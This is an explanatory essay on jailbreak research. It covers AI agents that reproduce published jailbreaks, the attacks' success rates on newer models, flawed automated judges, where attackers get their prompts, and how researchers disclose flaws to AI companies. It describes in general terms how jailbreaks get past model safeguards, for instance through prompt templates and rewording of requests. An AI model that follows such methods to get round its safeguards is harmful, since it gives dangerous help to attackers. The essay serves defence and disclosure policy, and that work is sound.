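Language models have made published attacks easier to apply. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent reads a jailbreak paper and plans the work, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. The agents ran on commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The system reproduced 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. When the researchers repeated the papers' own tests, the reproduced attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

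For eight of the attacks, the agents had no usable code from the original researchers. The average success rate for those eight was 90% in the original papers and 86% in the agents' versions. Withholding the code would therefore have done very little to keep the attacks from being reproduced.

Code made more difference in a separate test of five attacks, in which the agents built each attack once from its paper alone and once from the paper and the original code. The average success rate rose from 66.5% without the code to 86.3% with it. The gain ranged from about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks to 49 for one that needed a lot of supporting software. The average may not be typical, because Fang and colleagues included the attacks whose reproductions most exceeded the published rates.

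Neither result shows what happens when a paper leaves out its prompts. Many jailbreaks consist largely of a prompt template, and the agents copied the templates word for word from the papers. Withholding the templates could be a bigger obstacle than withholding code.

Published attacks work less well on newer models. The 30 attacks succeeded 74.5% of the time on average against OpenAI's GPT-4o but 29.5% against its later GPT-5.1. Researchers had mostly developed the attacks on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so part of the drop may be because the attacks weren't tuned for the newer model. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but one worked 94% of the time, and an attacker who can run all 30 needs only one that works. OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5.1.

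These rates may be too high, because Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each attack had succeeded. Automated judges often count willing answers as successes even when they aren't useful. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 330 responses in which a model had not refused a jailbreak, and counted a response as a success only if it completely answered the original harmful question. Their published figures imply 73 successes, but one existing judge counted 305. Another recognised only about a quarter of the real successes.

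Huang and colleagues then retested 11 published attacks on 12 models with their own judge. Success rates generally fell with newer models, and some attacks did much worse than the original papers had claimed. Many of these attacks reword the harmful request so heavily that the model answers a different question. Their strict definition of success may understate the danger, since an incomplete answer can still help someone who knows the subject. Even so, attackers who use published success rates to pick a method, and companies that use them to decide what to fix, may choose badly.

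### Where attackers get their jailbreaks

Most of the public evidence suggests that attackers learn from one another. An early study, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined jailbreak prompts that people were already using and sharing. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) combined a relabelled version of that study's data with archived pages from JailbreakChat, a website where users uploaded jailbreaks and voted for the ones that worked. The combined set contains 3,900 jailbreaks dated from February to December 2023.

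Piet and colleagues left out automatically optimised attacks, which are common in research papers. They considered these attacks rarer in practice because the attacks cost more and take more expertise. That is plausible, but a dataset that excludes them can't show how rare they are.

Researchers also learn from attackers. *Blind Compliance* (2026) analyses a jailbreak whose creator had already publicly taken credit for it. The paper's ethics statement argues that publication would mostly help defenders, because people who use jailbreaks share them freely with each other but few others study them.

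More recent monitoring also points to online communities. *PrompTrend* (2025) first found 42.9% of its jailbreaks on Discord, a chat service. Success rates were low, averaging 2.8% for jailbreaks from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub, where researchers often post code. A jailbreak may have been invented somewhere other than where it was first found, so a prompt on Discord could still be a simplified version of one from a paper.

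*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary conversations and did not become more complex over time. If many attackers had adopted elaborate methods from research, their attempts should have become more complex. But published attacks can also be simple, and a few skilled attackers would barely affect the overall figures.

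It is hard to tell reuse of a paper from independent discovery. A distinctive phrase that appears on a forum only after publication suggests copying, but the researchers may have taken it from another forum. Many people could also think of the same simple trick. A sudden rise in the use of an unusual method just after its publication would be better evidence. Providers can look for such a rise most easily, because privacy restrictions keep outside researchers from studying real user traffic.

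Defenders would have some trouble if attackers used more methods from papers. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own judgements largely prevented this, because the jailbreaks that people shared changed slowly. But the retrained detector still missed some automatically optimised attacks from research papers. A second system caught some of these by combining each suspicious prompt with several known harmful questions and checking whether a model answered. Without the published attacks, Piet and colleagues would have had no easy way to find this weakness in the detector.

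### What researchers tell companies first

Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the vendor a fixed period to repair it. Some who study AI systems do the same. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes flaws in systems that let AI agents make payments. The researchers notified three organisations on 6 July 2026, set a 90-day embargo, and left the exact code locations and proofs of concept out of the first public version of the paper.

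Jailbreak papers tend to be less specific about timing. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its team notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026 and was still in discussions with them when it submitted the paper. The paper came with a library of prompt templates from which the harmful requests had been removed. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports giving OpenAI the full technical details and templates before publication, but its ethics statement doesn't give the interval.

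*ADVERSA* (2026) took the opposite approach and gave companies no advance notice, because its successful jailbreaks used general strategies that other papers had already described. It withheld the exact prompts but offered them to researchers on request. These two decisions are consistent if the danger lies in the prompts' exact wording rather than the general strategy.

Researchers who report a jailbreak to a company may not get a useful reply. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two reports sent to Anthropic's user-safety address, in April and May 2026, that received no meaningful feedback. The researchers then wrote to individual Anthropic employees whose addresses they had found on papers, and one agreed to pass on the details. OpenAI thanked them and said it had forwarded their report to the relevant teams. This is only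 the researchers' account, and a company may act on a report without saying so.

Bug bounties give researchers another route, but each has its own rules about which findings qualify. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Google, for example, defined four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three in its vulnerability programme, and sent reports of prohibited content elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues found that many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. They think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media.

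Companies can also disagree about whether a finding is a flaw. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) concerns AI coding assistants that trust material from an attacker's code repository. Google filed a bug and left its product team to decide on a fix. GitHub, which hosts such repositories, replied that its service had no vulnerability and that the finding was outside its reward programme. Both responses are understandable, but the problem may go unfixed if each company considers it someone else's.

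Bounty programmes differ in what they make public. 0DIN, which pays for jailbreaks, publishes some of its findings. Its entry *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak* describes one technique in general terms and gives test scores for models from several companies, including Alibaba, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Such an entry can prompt other companies to test their own models, but it can also show attackers which models to try.

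### When several companies have the same weakness

A researcher whose attack works on many models has to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. If each of four companies has an independent 80% chance of blocking the attack within 90 days, there is only a 41% chance that all four will have blocked it by then, so publishing on day 90 would usually expose at least one of them. Waiting for the slowest company would leave users of all four models without public information about the attack, and still wouldn't protect old copies of open-weight models.

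Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports of a weakness with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have it too. The researcher therefore has to fill in a separate form for each company. The forms collect between 7 and 53 pieces of information, but often omit details the company needs to reproduce the problem.

An independent coordinator can do some of this work. The CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025) treated a jailbreak of one company's model much like a software flaw and gave it a numbered public notice. Three months later, the center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covered two jailbreaks that affected several companies' services.

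Longpre and colleagues propose making such coordination routine. Their FLARE-AI system, which builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw. A researcher completes one form and chooses which developers, coordinators and databases receive the report. The system does not store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves, but each additional recipient could leak the report. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions, but they have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

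Better coordination can't produce a complete fix where none exists. In June 2026 Anthropic said it had aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to develop, and to detect and stop the rest through monitoring. It requires customer data from the model to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A provider taking this approach might use a notice period to learn what an attack looks like in its traffic, even if it can't make the attack impossible.

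Some researchers see the lack of a complete fix as a reason to publish. *OTTER* (2026) describes a weakness in safeguards that rely on recognising toxic language. The researchers told OpenAI beforehand, but they argue that the whole field needs to understand the weakness because it comes from the design of such systems, not from one repairable bug. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the lack of a complete fix makes publication riskier, because attackers can use the knowledge for longer. Which side is right depends on whether defenders can build a different safeguard before many attackers learn to exploit the old one.

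### Openness and operational detail

Supporters of open publication argue that secrecy protects very little. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* argues this about its own attack, which anyone with ordinary access to the model could carry out. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes a public collection of jailbreaks called JailbreakBench, adds that developers can make models more resistant by training them on published jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's contributors sent the material to leading AI companies before releasing it.

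However, an attack that is easy to carry out may still be hard to think of. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) concerns an attack on privacy, not a jailbreak, but it starts from much the same claim, that the tools are widely available and motivated attackers could find the method themselves. Its author decided the finding was worth publishing but withheld the code and exact procedure. Readers can learn from the general account that the threat exists, but the least skilled attackers have to do some of the work themselves.

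Openness also lets outsiders check what companies and attackers claim. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, someone claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. When the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a different jailbreak, Anthropic complained, in a statement Willison quotes, that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed definition of a successful jailbreak and evidence that others can examine.

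Much of that checking doesn't require publishing working prompts to everyone. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) published its test scores but put selected test images and the models' full responses in a controlled-access archive. Other researchers can check the results if the archive's owners admit them, but critics of a company, researchers without a well-known employer and people in other countries may find it harder to get in. The arrangement works only if the owners judge requests fairly.
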